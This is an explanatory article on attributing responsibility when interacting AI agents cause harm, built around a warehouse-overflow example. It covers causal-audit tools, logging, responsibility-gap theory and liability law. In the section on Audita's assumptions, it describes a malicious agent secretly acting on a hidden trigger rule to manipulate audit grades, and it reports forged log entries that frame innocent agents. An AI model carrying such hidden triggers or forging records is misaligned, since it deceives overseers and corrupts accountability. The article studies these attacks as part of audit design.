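In its last step, Audita removes the proposed cause and reruns the relevant part of the incident. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set margin. This replay is exact if the investigator can hold the model, the software and every source of randomness constant. Provider-hosted models may respond differently each time, so Audita has to compare failure rates over many runs.

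Identifying a cause can take many runs, and a weak cause could easily go unreported. Du and Chen give a formula for limiting false reports to 5%. With 100 runs of the original incident and 100 with the cause removed, Audita reports the cause only if the failure rate falls by about 30 percentage points more than the margin. Reducing those 30 points to 10 takes nearly 900 runs of each version.

A replay must also start from the same conditions as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that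 position too, all 24 matched the original run.

The final result was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. The test used no language model and doesn't show how often such differences change an agent's behaviour. It does support rerunning the unaltered incident first, as a precaution, and reporting how often the rerun matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such figure reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed. In exact mode, Audita stops if the unaltered replay doesn't reproduce the record.

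### What the Audita experiments found

Du and Chen tested Audita on the maths team, which had a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined the answers, and a verifier. They planted faults and measured each method's error as the total difference between its grades and the correct ones, so a perfect method scores 0.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 |
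| Replay that changes one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without rules of conduct | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with rules of conduct | 0.159 |

The rules of conduct state what each agent was supposed to do. Without them, Audita did no better than replays that change one step at a time, so the improvement here came from the rules, not from grading causes. The correct grades also relied on the same rules and theory of causation that Audita used, which gave it an advantage. With the weakest of the three models, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita.

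Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents based on the structure of 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on sufficient causes, overtaken causes, omissions or chains of delegation. This mainly confirms that the software applies its own definition correctly, because the benchmark's correct answers follow from that definition.

In 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, the language models named a culprit every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74, a machine struck a maintenance worker because someone had failed to order it to stop. The models blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed the person who had failed to act among the candidates. An investigator who asks a model "which agent caused this?" should therefore include the people who were supposed to step in among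 the candidates, and should not take a confident answer as evidence that there was a culprit. The models tested were older open ones, so current models may do better.

In 450 tests, forged entries always framed an innocent agent when the log was unsigned and had no effect when it was signed. Audita can't stop someone from deleting entries, but it can detect the gap and give a range instead of a single grade. If someone deleted the restocking agent's order from Firm A's record, the purchasing agent's grade would become "between 1/2 and 1", because the remaining evidence would no longer rule out that it acted alone.

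Audita's advantage disappears when it has only an ordinary log. On Who&When, which doesn't allow replays, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time and the right step 32.1% of the time. A language model using the three original procedures scored 41–51% and 26–34%, respectively. A firm therefore has to install Audita before a failure to get that advantage.

It is also practical only for fairly small incidents. The calculation took 0.9 seconds with eight possible causes and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each one added. At that rate, 20 possible causes would take more than an hour.

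### The assumptions behind the grades

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, one of which is that the investigator can replay the system exactly. Companies that use hosted models can rarely do this, and nearly all the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. So most firms would have to settle for the statistical version.

Another assumption is that nobody steals the keys that agents use to sign messages. Even with secure keys, a malicious participant can manipulate the grades. Suppose Firm B's agent secretly follows the rule "ship 600 pallets whenever Firm A asks about prices". An innocent question from Firm A's agent would then be a real cause of the overflow and receive a grade of 1. Du and Chen ran such attacks in 600 incidents, and every one raised the victim's grade to 1. Audita never marked any victim as at fault, because the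 victims had followed their rules, but the grade alone would have been misleading.

The most demanding assumption is that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel. In the warehouse, this assumption fails where it matters most, because only the stock record links the two buying agents. If the record lies outside the channel, Audita can grade the orders correctly but can't show that one ambiguous label led to both. Firm A would learn which agents to repair, but not that it should change the label.

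Du and Chen measured the effect of an incomplete record by moving 31% of the coordination in their simulations off the recorded channel. Audita then underestimated responsibility by about 0.16 on its scale, but it never assigned too much to anyone in 1,200 incidents. A high grade may therefore still be informative when the record is incomplete, but a grade of 0 means only that the recorded evidence shows no contribution.

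This limitation matters in practice because Reid and colleagues found that companies' agents interact mostly through shared files. A firm could reduce the problem by recording each time an agent reads or changes a shared file and treating that event as a message. The record would still omit the decisions people make in meetings and their reasons, such as why the approval rule treats silence as consent.

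Audita also needs an outcome that becomes true at a particular time. An overflow qualifies, but a slow rise in prices through tacit collusion may not, because no single moment separates acceptable prices from harmful ones. Du and Chen's evidence comes from simulations and a small maths team, not yet from physical robots or commercial systems.

### How much of a delegation chain survives in the log

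An investigator can't grade anyone unless the log records at least who acted and on whose behalf. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a log does this. It defines a delegation chain as the sequence from whatever carried out an action back to the person or organisation that started it. For one of Firm A's orders, the chain might contain the ordering tool, the restocking agent, a planning agent that assigned the task, and the operations manager who set the goal.

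Their main measure is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain:

attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions

Relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs between agents. A companion measure, attribution chain depth, is the average number of links the auditor can recover, starting with whatever carried out the action and stopping at the first gap.

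Suppose Firm A's agents place ten orders, each with the four links above. The log preserves the whole chain for six orders. For the other four, the agents used a shared account, so the auditor can identify the ordering tool but not the agent behind it. Completeness is 60%, and depth is (6 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 2.8 links. If the log had instead lost only the manager's name for those four orders, completeness would still be 60%, but depth would be 3.6. The second log is more useful to an engineer, who can use it to identify the agent to repair.

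An auditor must know the true chains to calculate these figures, and the easiest way is probably to run test tasks with known delegations and check how many the log preserves. Nian and colleagues don't report completeness for any deployed system, but they do examine Aegis, a tool that some of them built to check and record each tool call before it runs. Aegis adds a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds and produces signed records, but it records the immediate actor and the session, not the full chain. The protocol that Eon used to connect its agents left a similar gap.

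Nian and colleagues describe a way to tell which agent wrote which part of a document without a log. Their method plants faint statistical patterns in each agent's word choice, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent. But in a test that stripped out all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. An auditor also can't use the patterns to learn who gave an agent its task if that information never appeared in the text.

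A complete chain is not enough to establish a cause. Firm A might recover every link behind both orders and the late duplicate, but it couldn't tell from the chains alone that the duplicate made no difference. When several agents produce an outcome together, Nian and colleagues replace the single chain with a map of which agents influenced which others. The auditor then has to recover the relevant part of that map.

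The chain may also cross into another company. Firm A can trace an order back to its own manager, but only Firm B can trace the acceptance back through its sales agent to whoever set that agent's limits. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how parties that each hold part of the record could reach a joint finding without any of them seeing all of it.

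## Whether responsibility can always be divided among the parties

Firm A and Firm B could compile a complete record of the overflow together and still be unable to tell from it who is responsible. Being responsible means being answerable for an outcome, whether by explaining it, accepting blame or paying for the damage, and a party can help cause an outcome without being answerable for it. Firm B's acceptance of the orders received the highest possible causal grade, because declining both would have prevented the overflow. But a seller doesn't normally have to check whether a customer has room, so Firm B may owe nothing. The restocking agent's order was also a cause, but software can't compensate anyone, so Firm A may have to pay instead, even if none of its managers saw the order.

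An outcome can also depend on interaction and still be clearly one party's responsibility. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a 2024 experiment that combined two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together they produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. The experiment was about deliberate misuse, and anyone who combined the models for that purpose would be responsible for the result.

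### Many hands, learning machines and crumple zones

Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in government. Many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the group as a whole. Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

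Each of these tests allows different excuses. At Firm A, the employee who labelled the field "available" might say that the label made no difference, because the approver should have stopped the orders anyway. The approver might say there was no time to read them. An investigator can accept or reject each excuse separately, and so may find several people responsible, or nobody.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias traces the difficulty to the machine rather than to the number of people involved. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this is no longer justified for machines that learn, because the manufacturer and operator can't predict, even in principle, how such a machine will behave. Society must then either stop using these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

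The warehouse doesn't seem to be such a case. Nobody at Firm A predicted that the agents would misread the label, but one test with the real stock record would have revealed the mistake. A firm can expect an agent to make mistakes even if it can't predict which ones. Deploying the agent without a limit on order size is a human decision that someone can answer for. Matthias's argument is stronger for agents that keep changing after deployment, or that deal with agents their deployer knows nothing about.

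People may also respond to a gap by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Firm A's approver could easily end up in this position. If only a few orders arrived and the approver ignored them, blaming the approver seems fair. But if orders arrived faster than one person could check them, the managers who set that workload would deserve more of the blame.

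One reply is that existing institutions can deal with gaps in responsibility, a view that *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) attributes to the philosopher Königs. For example, employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes, and insurers pay for accidents that were nobody's fault.

This reply is convincing for compensation but less so for other kinds of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga list four gaps that philosophers have distinguished, which roughly concern who deserves blame, who owes those affected an explanation, who must answer to the public, and who has a duty to prevent harm. An insurer could pay for all the damage from the overflow without anyone at Firm A learning that the label needs changing.

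### When nobody could have guaranteed a different outcome

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines a party as responsible for an outcome if it could have taken an action that prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. A responsibility gap occurs when no party meets this condition. When more than one does, responsibility is diffused, and each can blame the others.

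In one example, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both do, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by not polluting. In another example, a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and a governor both support clemency. If both refuse, neither is responsible on this definition, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

Both patterns can occur in the warehouse, which has 400 free spaces. If the supplier must deliver whatever the two agents order, the results are:

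| Orders | Who could have guaranteed that there was no overflow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 300 pallets, from agents run by different firms | Either firm | Diffused responsibility |
| Two of 600, from agents run by different firms | Neither firm | Gap |
| Two of 600, from agents that Firm A runs | Firm A | One responsible party |
| Two of 600, from different firms, with an approver who can hold both | The approver | One responsible party |

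The last three rows have the same number of pallets, so whether there is a gap depends partly on how an investigator groups the agents. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Assigning responsibility this way removes the gap in the third row.

Changing the order of decisions sometimes removes a gap too. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men that will be disqualified unless the woman and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If all three choose at once, none of them can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. This doesn't help with two firms that each order 600 pallets, because the firm that goes first can't stop the other's order, and the firm that goes second is too late.

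Firm A could remove the gap by giving an approver the final decision, as in the last row of the table. But if the approver has too little time to use that power, the same design creates a moral crumple zone. An auditor should therefore check whether the person with the final decision also has the time and information to make it.

Finding every responsibility gap in a large system may be impractical. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is computationally hard even when each party acts only once and in a fixed order. Thirty parties with two options each can produce more than a billion combinations of choices.

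### A theorem about loops of people and agents

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further and argue that some responsibility can't belong to anyone once agents become autonomous enough. Their theorem, published in April 2026, covers any method that gives each person or agent a share of responsibility. They propose four axioms that a legitimate method must satisfy:

- **Attributability.** A party can have a share only if it had some causal effect on the outcome.
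- **Foreseeability Bound.** A party's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one party's share must reach a fixed minimum above zero.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops that include both people and agents, where each member influences the next. For example, the purchasing agent, the approver and the restocking agent form a loop if the purchasing agent's orders go to the approver, the approver's decisions affect what the restocking agent orders, and those orders change the stock record that the purchasing agent reads.

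Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's independence in two ways. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside the range its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Compound autonomy is the product of the two, so an agent that scores 0.9 on both has a compound autonomy of 0.81.

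Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any agent in the loop. The proof depends on a lemma, or intermediate result, which holds that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. These are outcomes that only the loop's members can affect. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ either. For a loop of |C| members, this gives

total of all shares ≤ |C| × (1 − Λ)

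Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/|C|

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. With a compound autonomy of 0.81, each share is at most 0.19 and the total at most 0.57, so 0.43 of the responsibility can't be assigned. The approver is the only person in this loop, so a human bears at most 0.19, and the other 0.38 would belong to software.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples fall below the threshold. One is a hospital with a Λ of 0.175 and the other is a group of trading agents with a Λ of 0.621, both with a smallest loop of three. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems. As they acknowledge, this only checks that the model is internally consistent, because they calculated the gaps from the same formulas.

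If the theorem were right, no audit or oversight board could close the gap without reducing the agents' autonomy, as Tibebu and Shemtaga argue. In their model, transparency helps only by making an agent's beliefs easier to predict, which counts as reducing its autonomy.

### Why the theorem doesn't establish a gap

The lemma depends on a faulty step. Tibebu and Shemtaga limit how much information a member has about the outcome, then conclude that the probability the member gives the outcome is limited in the same way. But information measures how far knowledge changes a probability from its starting point, which can already be high. For example, a person who knows nothing about how a fair coin will land still gives heads a probability of 0.5.

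Suppose the warehouse overflows in 40% of weeks. A member of the loop with no other information should put the probability of an overflow at 0.40, although the lemma sets a maximum of 0.19. Three such members could have shares of up to 0.40 each, or 1.20 in total, so they could divide all the responsibility equally without violating any axiom.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes the missing starting point. It gives the inequality

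foresight ≤ base rate + √(information / 2)

where the base rate is how often the outcome happens anyway. The base rate then disappears from the final result without any justification. A corrected theorem would have to keep it, and the gap would then depend on how rare the outcome was as well as how autonomous the agents were.

The appendix also gives a version of the proof based on how accurately one member can predict another's actions. This version doesn't solve the problem, because different actions can have the same result. The approver might be certain that the warehouse will overflow without being able to predict whether an agent will order 500, 600 or 700 pallets.

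The axioms can conflict even without a loop, an AI system or a second person. Suppose a driver takes a risk that has a 30% chance of injuring someone, and the injury happens. The Foreseeability Bound limits the driver's share to 0.30. Nobody else contributed, so the remaining 0.70 can't be assigned and Completeness fails. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that responsibility can always be fully assigned when there is no loop. Their proof for systems below the threshold assumes that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1, but here the only probability is the driver's 0.30.

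The conflict comes from treating foresight as a limit on each party's share. In ordinary negligence law, foreseeability is more like a pass-or-fail test. If an injury was a foreseeable result of careless driving, the driver is normally liable for all of it, not 30%. Tibebu and Shemtaga base their axiom partly on proposals to scale liability to the probability that a defendant caused the harm. But that probability is judged after the injury, and here it is close to 100%.

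Under the formula, Firm A could also apparently close its gap by adding three members to the loop who knew no more than the others. With the same compound autonomy of 0.81, up to 1.14 could be assigned across a loop of six, which is more than enough. This is odd, because Thompson's problem suggests that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people contribute.

The proof also leaves out people who may deserve much of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcomes in question, because an outsider's action doesn't change the rules the members follow. But an outsider's action can change the information the members act on. For example, the employee who chose the label "available" is outside the loop, and a clearer label would have prevented the overflow.

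The theorem therefore doesn't show that highly autonomous agents create responsibility that nobody can bear. But if nobody may bear more responsibility than the probability of harm they could have foreseen, some responsibility for improbable harms will often go unassigned, with or without AI.

### How liability rules assign the whole loss

Courts don't have to accept the Foreseeability Bound. Strict liability makes a party pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took reasonable care and, in its purest form, even if it could not have foreseen the harm.

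Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. This rule also conflicts with the Foreseeability Bound, and it doesn't fit Completeness. If three firms are each liable for the whole loss, their shares add up to 3, although the injured person can collect only once. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of Completeness because it leaves none of the loss unassigned, but it does so by letting the shares overlap.

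Suppose pallets stacked in an aisle fall and injure a lorry driver, who loses £100,000. If three firms were liable and each firm's share were capped at 19%, the driver would receive at most £57,000. Under joint and several liability, the driver could claim the full £100,000 from any one of them.

The disadvantage is that one firm may pay for the others' mistakes, especially if the others are bankrupt or nobody can identify them. This is more likely when agents deal with strangers on the open web. Still, the law can assign the full cost of an injury whenever at least one liable party can pay. Blame, unlike that cost, doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. The approver and the employee who wrote the label could both deserve serious blame, and neither would deserve less because of the other.

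### California removes one defence

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. If the injured driver sued in California, Firm A couldn't escape liability by claiming that its restocking agent had acted on its own.

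Firm A could still argue that it didn't cause the injury, that the injury was unforeseeable, or that Firm B was also at fault, so AB 316 is not a strict liability rule. According to the California Legislature's analysis, tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, allows defences when the harm has an independent cause, and AI's autonomy complicates this. The law firm Baker Botts considers the change modest because courts would probably have reached the same conclusion anyway.

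AB 316 doesn't specify how to divide liability when agents from several companies interact. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that it assumes a single AI system with an identifiable developer and user, and that it doesn't say which company loses the defence when three companies' systems are involved. On a plain reading, though, every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm loses it, so the more serious problem is dividing the loss among them.

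Srinivasan finds three existing legal doctrines difficult to apply:

- The component parts doctrine, which covers products assembled from other companies' parts, assumes that someone chose the parts in advance. An agent may choose other agents while it works, so it is unclear whether its developer counts as the assembler.
- Respondeat superior makes a principal, such as an employer, answer for actions it authorised an agent or employee to take. If one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, it may be unclear who authorised the second agent's action.
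- The rules on joint wrongdoers can cover several companies, but a court needs evidence of what each contributed. Without a record of the messages between agents, the injured person may be unable to provide it.

Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs of each handoff and a standard way to identify each agent's developer. She also wants legislators to specify who pays, for instance through joint and several liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. With shares based on fault, the injured driver still has to show what each company did wrong. Under joint and several liability, the driver only has to prove that one company is liable, and the companies have a reason to keep good logs because they must divide the damages among themselves. The presumption is simpler, but it could make the coordinating agent's developer pay for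 a fault in another company's agent that it had no chance to inspect.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties that companies owe to regulators but is not a general system for compensating people. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, although agents are not a separate legal category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise concludes that agents are regulated despite the lack of a legal definition.

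A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend on its role. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a company that builds an agent and launches it under its own name may count as the agent's provider, even if another company supplied the model. A company that only uses an agent is normally its deployer, but it can become a provider. If Firm A built its buying agents on another company's model, it might be both their provider and their deployer. The model provider's compliance work wouldn't cover those agents.

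Among the AI systems the Act permits, those it classifies as high-risk face the strictest rules, most of which are not yet in force. An amendment adopted in May postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment delayed the rules without fixing the Act's problems.

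Many agents will remain outside these rules. Firm A's buying agents probably aren't high-risk, because ordering stock isn't one of the listed purposes. An agent that decides whether someone receives welfare benefits is probably high-risk.

Nugteren finds that the Act already covers interaction to some extent for high-risk systems. Providers must assess reasonably foreseeable risks before a system goes on the market, and afterwards they must analyse how it interacts with other systems. Deployers must monitor it in use. Draft guidelines from May 2026 also treat several components as a single system if together they influence a high-risk decision. A welfare office therefore couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a decision among several small agents.

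The draft guidelines don't solve the problem of agents that are controlled by different organisations and serve no common high-risk purpose. Each provider sees only its own part of the interaction, and the Act has no mechanism for providers to combine what they find. Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities, while providers of the most capable general-purpose models report them to the EU's AI Office. An incident could involve both kinds of provider, and no authority would receive a full account of it.

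It is also unclear what obligations model providers have when harm arises only from interaction. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recognises this risk. But the code doesn't explain how to reduce it or whether model providers are responsible for it.

Nugteren proposes dividing duties according to what each party can see. Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact, and state where they haven't tested these interactions. Companies that build or deploy agents would do most of the testing, because they know where the agents will work. The AI Office would develop procedures for joint investigations. This division seems sensible, but Firm A still couldn't test its agents against Firm B's without Firm B's help.

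Compensation comes from other laws. The website Agent Liability EU explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows joint and several liability when several parties contribute to the same damage. The directive gave member states until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. The directive protects individuals, so it could help the injured lorry driver but not Firm A, whose losses are commercial.

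Tacit collusion is harder to deal with because, if suppliers' pricing agents keep prices high without communicating, Firm A may have nobody to sue. Competition law, which Nugteren suggests may be the better tool for collusion between agents, usually requires evidence of an agreement or some contact between competitors, and tacit collusion involves neither. Joint and several liability wouldn't help, because it applies only to parties that are already liable. Lawmakers would first have to give suppliers a new duty, such as testing whether their pricing agents keep prices high when they compete against copies of themselves.

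## Deciding what belongs inside the audited system

A test for tacit collusion has to include several competing sellers, because a pricing agent on its own has no rival prices to follow. Every audit involves a similar choice of system boundary, the line between the system and its surroundings. Auditors examine interactions inside the boundary and whatever crosses it, and they make assumptions about the rest.

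For example, an auditor who draws the boundary around Firm A's purchasing agent would approve its order for 300 pallets by assuming that nobody else at the firm is ordering at the same time. If the auditor writes this assumption down, a warehouse manager can point out that it is false.

Assumptions about suppliers are just as easy to overlook. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. An audit that assumed the model would always be available would have missed this risk.

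### Keeping the boundary fixed

*A Formal Theory on Problem Space as a Semantic World Model* (SureshKumar and Kannan, 2026) formally defines the boundary for systems engineers. It sorts everything relevant into the system, external systems and the environment, with no overlap between them. External systems exchange information, materials or energy with the system, and the environment supplies outside influences. In an audit of the purchasing agent, the external systems would include the stock record, the approver and Firm B's sales agent, while the environment might include a heatwave that raises demand.

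Once the auditor has drawn the boundary, every interaction falls into one of four classes. When the purchasing agent's model passes a plan to its harness, the interaction is internal. A reading from the stock record is inbound, and an order to Firm B is outbound. The restocking agent's order to Firm B is external, because neither end is inside the boundary.

SureshKumar and Kannan want to prevent the common error of counting something as part of the system when claiming success but not when explaining a failure. For example, Firm A might report that its ordering system has halved shortages, partly because the approver caught several bad orders. After the overflow, Firm A might move the approver outside the system's boundary by saying that the system worked as designed and the approver made a mistake.

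They propose declaring the boundary before making any claims and then using it for both successes and failures. An analyst can still redraw it, for instance to study one component, but must then reclassify every interaction to match. Redrawing the boundary changes whether the cause of an event counts as internal, which affects who has to answer for it and what the auditor has to check. It never changes whether the event happened, so the warehouse overflows under any boundary.

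SureshKumar and Kannan support the theory with proofs, a traffic-light example and an imagined conversation between an engineer and a client, so its value in real audits is unproven. A fixed boundary can also be in the wrong place. If Firm A always excludes the approver, its boundary is consistent, but its audits will never examine the approver's workload.

### What to include for a single agent

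Zhu and Cai's formula S = (M, H, E, U), which covers the model, harness, environment and principal, is a useful starting point for a single agent. It includes the environment in the unit under evaluation, so Firm A's stock record and warehouse belong inside. SureshKumar and Kannan define the environment as outside the system, so an auditor who uses the word should specify which meaning applies.

Each part of the formula can cause failures that a test of the model alone would miss. The purchasing agent's duplicate order, for example, came from the harness. Zhu and Cai count retries, credentials and checks on finished work as parts of the harness. They also argue that an auditor should compare the actual result with what the principal wanted, rather than only asking the model whether it succeeded. At Firm A, an auditor would do this by counting pallets.

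The approver acts on Firm A's behalf but is not U. Zhu and Cai distinguish the principal who grants authority from an operator who approves or interrupts the agent's work. They warn that a takeover button doesn't prove anyone has effective control. An auditor therefore has to check what Firm A authorised and, separately, whether the approver could enforce it.

The lorry drivers delegated nothing, so they stay outside S. If they counted as part of U, Firm A's consent might seem to cover them too. But an audit shouldn't ignore them just because they are outside S. Zhu and Cai use affected outsiders' complaints, and the harm they suffer, as evidence when checking the system and repairing the damage.

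The formula describes one agent at a time. Firm A's two buying agents have the same model, environment and principal, and each is part of the other's environment. If a tester copies the stock record but leaves out the other agent, the result applies only to a warehouse with one buyer.

### What existing audits examine

Davis and colleagues reviewed how AI audits examine the connections between parts of a system. Their November 2024 searches and their own collection produced 4,259 documents, including 1,443 duplicates. After screening, they kept 58 that proposed, conducted or discussed an audit going beyond the model. About two-thirds of these proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

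The review appeared in August 2026, but its searches ended before many current agents existed. Only 29.3% of the documents it covered dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, and healthcare was the most common area of use. The review is therefore better evidence about auditing habits than about current audits of agents.

Davis and colleagues found that audits examine integration between the components of a single system, between a system and its surroundings, and between AI systems. In a hospital, auditors might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format, how doctors use the model's recommendations, or how one model predicts risk from another model's summaries of patient records. An audit can cover all three kinds of integration. Mökander and colleagues, for instance, propose separate examinations of the model, the application and the organisation's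 governance.

Firm A could have a failure in each place. The ambiguous label affects what reaches the model, the approver is part of the surroundings, and the two buying agents are separate AI systems. But most of the audits between systems that Davis and colleagues found concerned a general-purpose model built into a more specialised product. These audits usually examined the model provider's risks and the deployer's risks separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. Agents that interact as peers, like those of Firm A and Firm B, received less attention.

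The people who take part also influence what an audit examines. Davis and colleagues found these roles in the 58 documents:

| Role | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Developers | 46.6% |
| Auditors | 44.8% |
| Experts in the area of use | 44.8% |
| End users | 39.7% |
| Outside vendors | 25.9% |
| Policymakers | 17.2% |
| System operators | 13.8% |
| Managers | 10.3% |
| Automated agents and robots | 5.2% |

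Developers mostly examined connections between components, while experts and end users examined how a system fit its surroundings. Managers and policymakers were more prominent in audits that spanned more than one system. System operators are rare in the table, although the approver at Firm A, who knows how many orders arrive in an hour, might count as one. In two-thirds of the documents, several roles shared the work, which can make it unclear who is responsible for the findings.

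Davis and colleagues selected these audits for looking beyond the model, but even these often relied on model scores. Technical performance was the quality they assessed most often, in 69.0% of the documents. Three qualities specific to integration were much rarer: compatibility (whether connected parts work together) appeared in 10.3%, completeness (whether a process has everything it needs) in 8.6%, and oversight (whether someone has clear authority over decisions) in 6.9%.

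Davis and colleagues say that many of the documents present a model's performance as that of the whole system, although their discussion doesn't give a number. Their example, an audit of systems that classify melanoma, measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects). A clinic would also need to know whether its photographs suit the model and what doctors do when they disagree with its classification.

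They also cite a 2025 count of available measures for responsible AI by Rismani and colleagues, in which 57.3% targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. The count doesn't show how often auditors make the mistake, but it suggests one reason for it, since auditors have far fewer measures to choose from for a whole system than for a model.

In aerospace, by contrast, auditors must test system-level faults with system-level evidence. Davis and colleagues draw their main warning from the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed 346 people. They identify two primary contributors: Boeing updated and deployed flight-control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and pilots lacked training in countering the resulting errors. An audit of the software alone would not have covered the pilots' training.

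### Why a boundary is a value judgement

Auditors sometimes limit an audit to what they can access. Davis and colleagues describe how Wilson and colleagues (2021) audited one product of the hiring company Pymetrics but excluded its use alongside other tools because they lacked access. Wilson and colleagues stated this limit openly; otherwise, a reader could have taken the result as a judgement on the whole hiring process.

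In *The Systems Approach* (1968), the systems theorist C. West Churchman suggested a more principled approach, which is to ask whether something matters to the system's objectives and whether the people running the system can do anything about it. If both answers are yes, it belongs inside the system, and if it matters but they can't change it, it belongs to the environment. The answers depend on whose objectives the analyst considers. For example, the drivers' waiting time matters to the drivers but may not matter to Firm A's purchasing manager.

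Churchman's student Werner Ulrich developed this point in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). Ulrich argues that the choice of boundary determines which facts seem relevant and reflects a judgement about whose interests count. Technical expertise alone can't settle that choice. Boundary critique is the practice of making such judgements explicit and questioning them.

Ulrich provides twelve questions, in four groups of three. An analyst answers each one twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be. A difference between the two answers shows where someone might challenge the boundary. In brief, and with invented answers for Firm A, they are:

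| Topic | Questions | What an auditor might notice at Firm A |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the system serve? What is its purpose? What counts as success? | Firm A measures shortages avoided but not how long drivers wait |
| Power | Who can change what counts as success? What do they control? What can't they control? | Managers treat the approver's workload as fixed, although they set it |
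| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? What knowledge is relevant? What do people rely on to guarantee success? | Nobody has asked the warehouse clerks, and everyone relies on the approver |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? How can they challenge the system? Whose view of the world prevails? | The drivers have no representative and nowhere to complain |

These questions help with a weakness in the formal method. SureshKumar and Kannan start from the goals of stakeholders, whom they define broadly enough to include anyone the system affects. But their proofs can't detect that an analyst has forgotten a group. An analyst who leaves the drivers off the list of stakeholders can follow every rule and still conclude that the queue outside the warehouse is irrelevant.

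Ulrich's questions don't determine which boundary is right. Firm A could answer all twelve and still choose a narrow boundary. Ulrich wouldn't necessarily see this as a failure, because the questions are meant to expose a judgement that others can dispute. The method therefore works best if people outside the boundary, such as the drivers, can see the answers.

### When to stop widening

If every boundary is open to challenge, an audit could keep growing. An auditor could trace the ambiguous label to the employee who wrote it, then to that employee's training, then to the software company whose form allowed a one-word label. Firm A can't pay an auditor to follow every such link.

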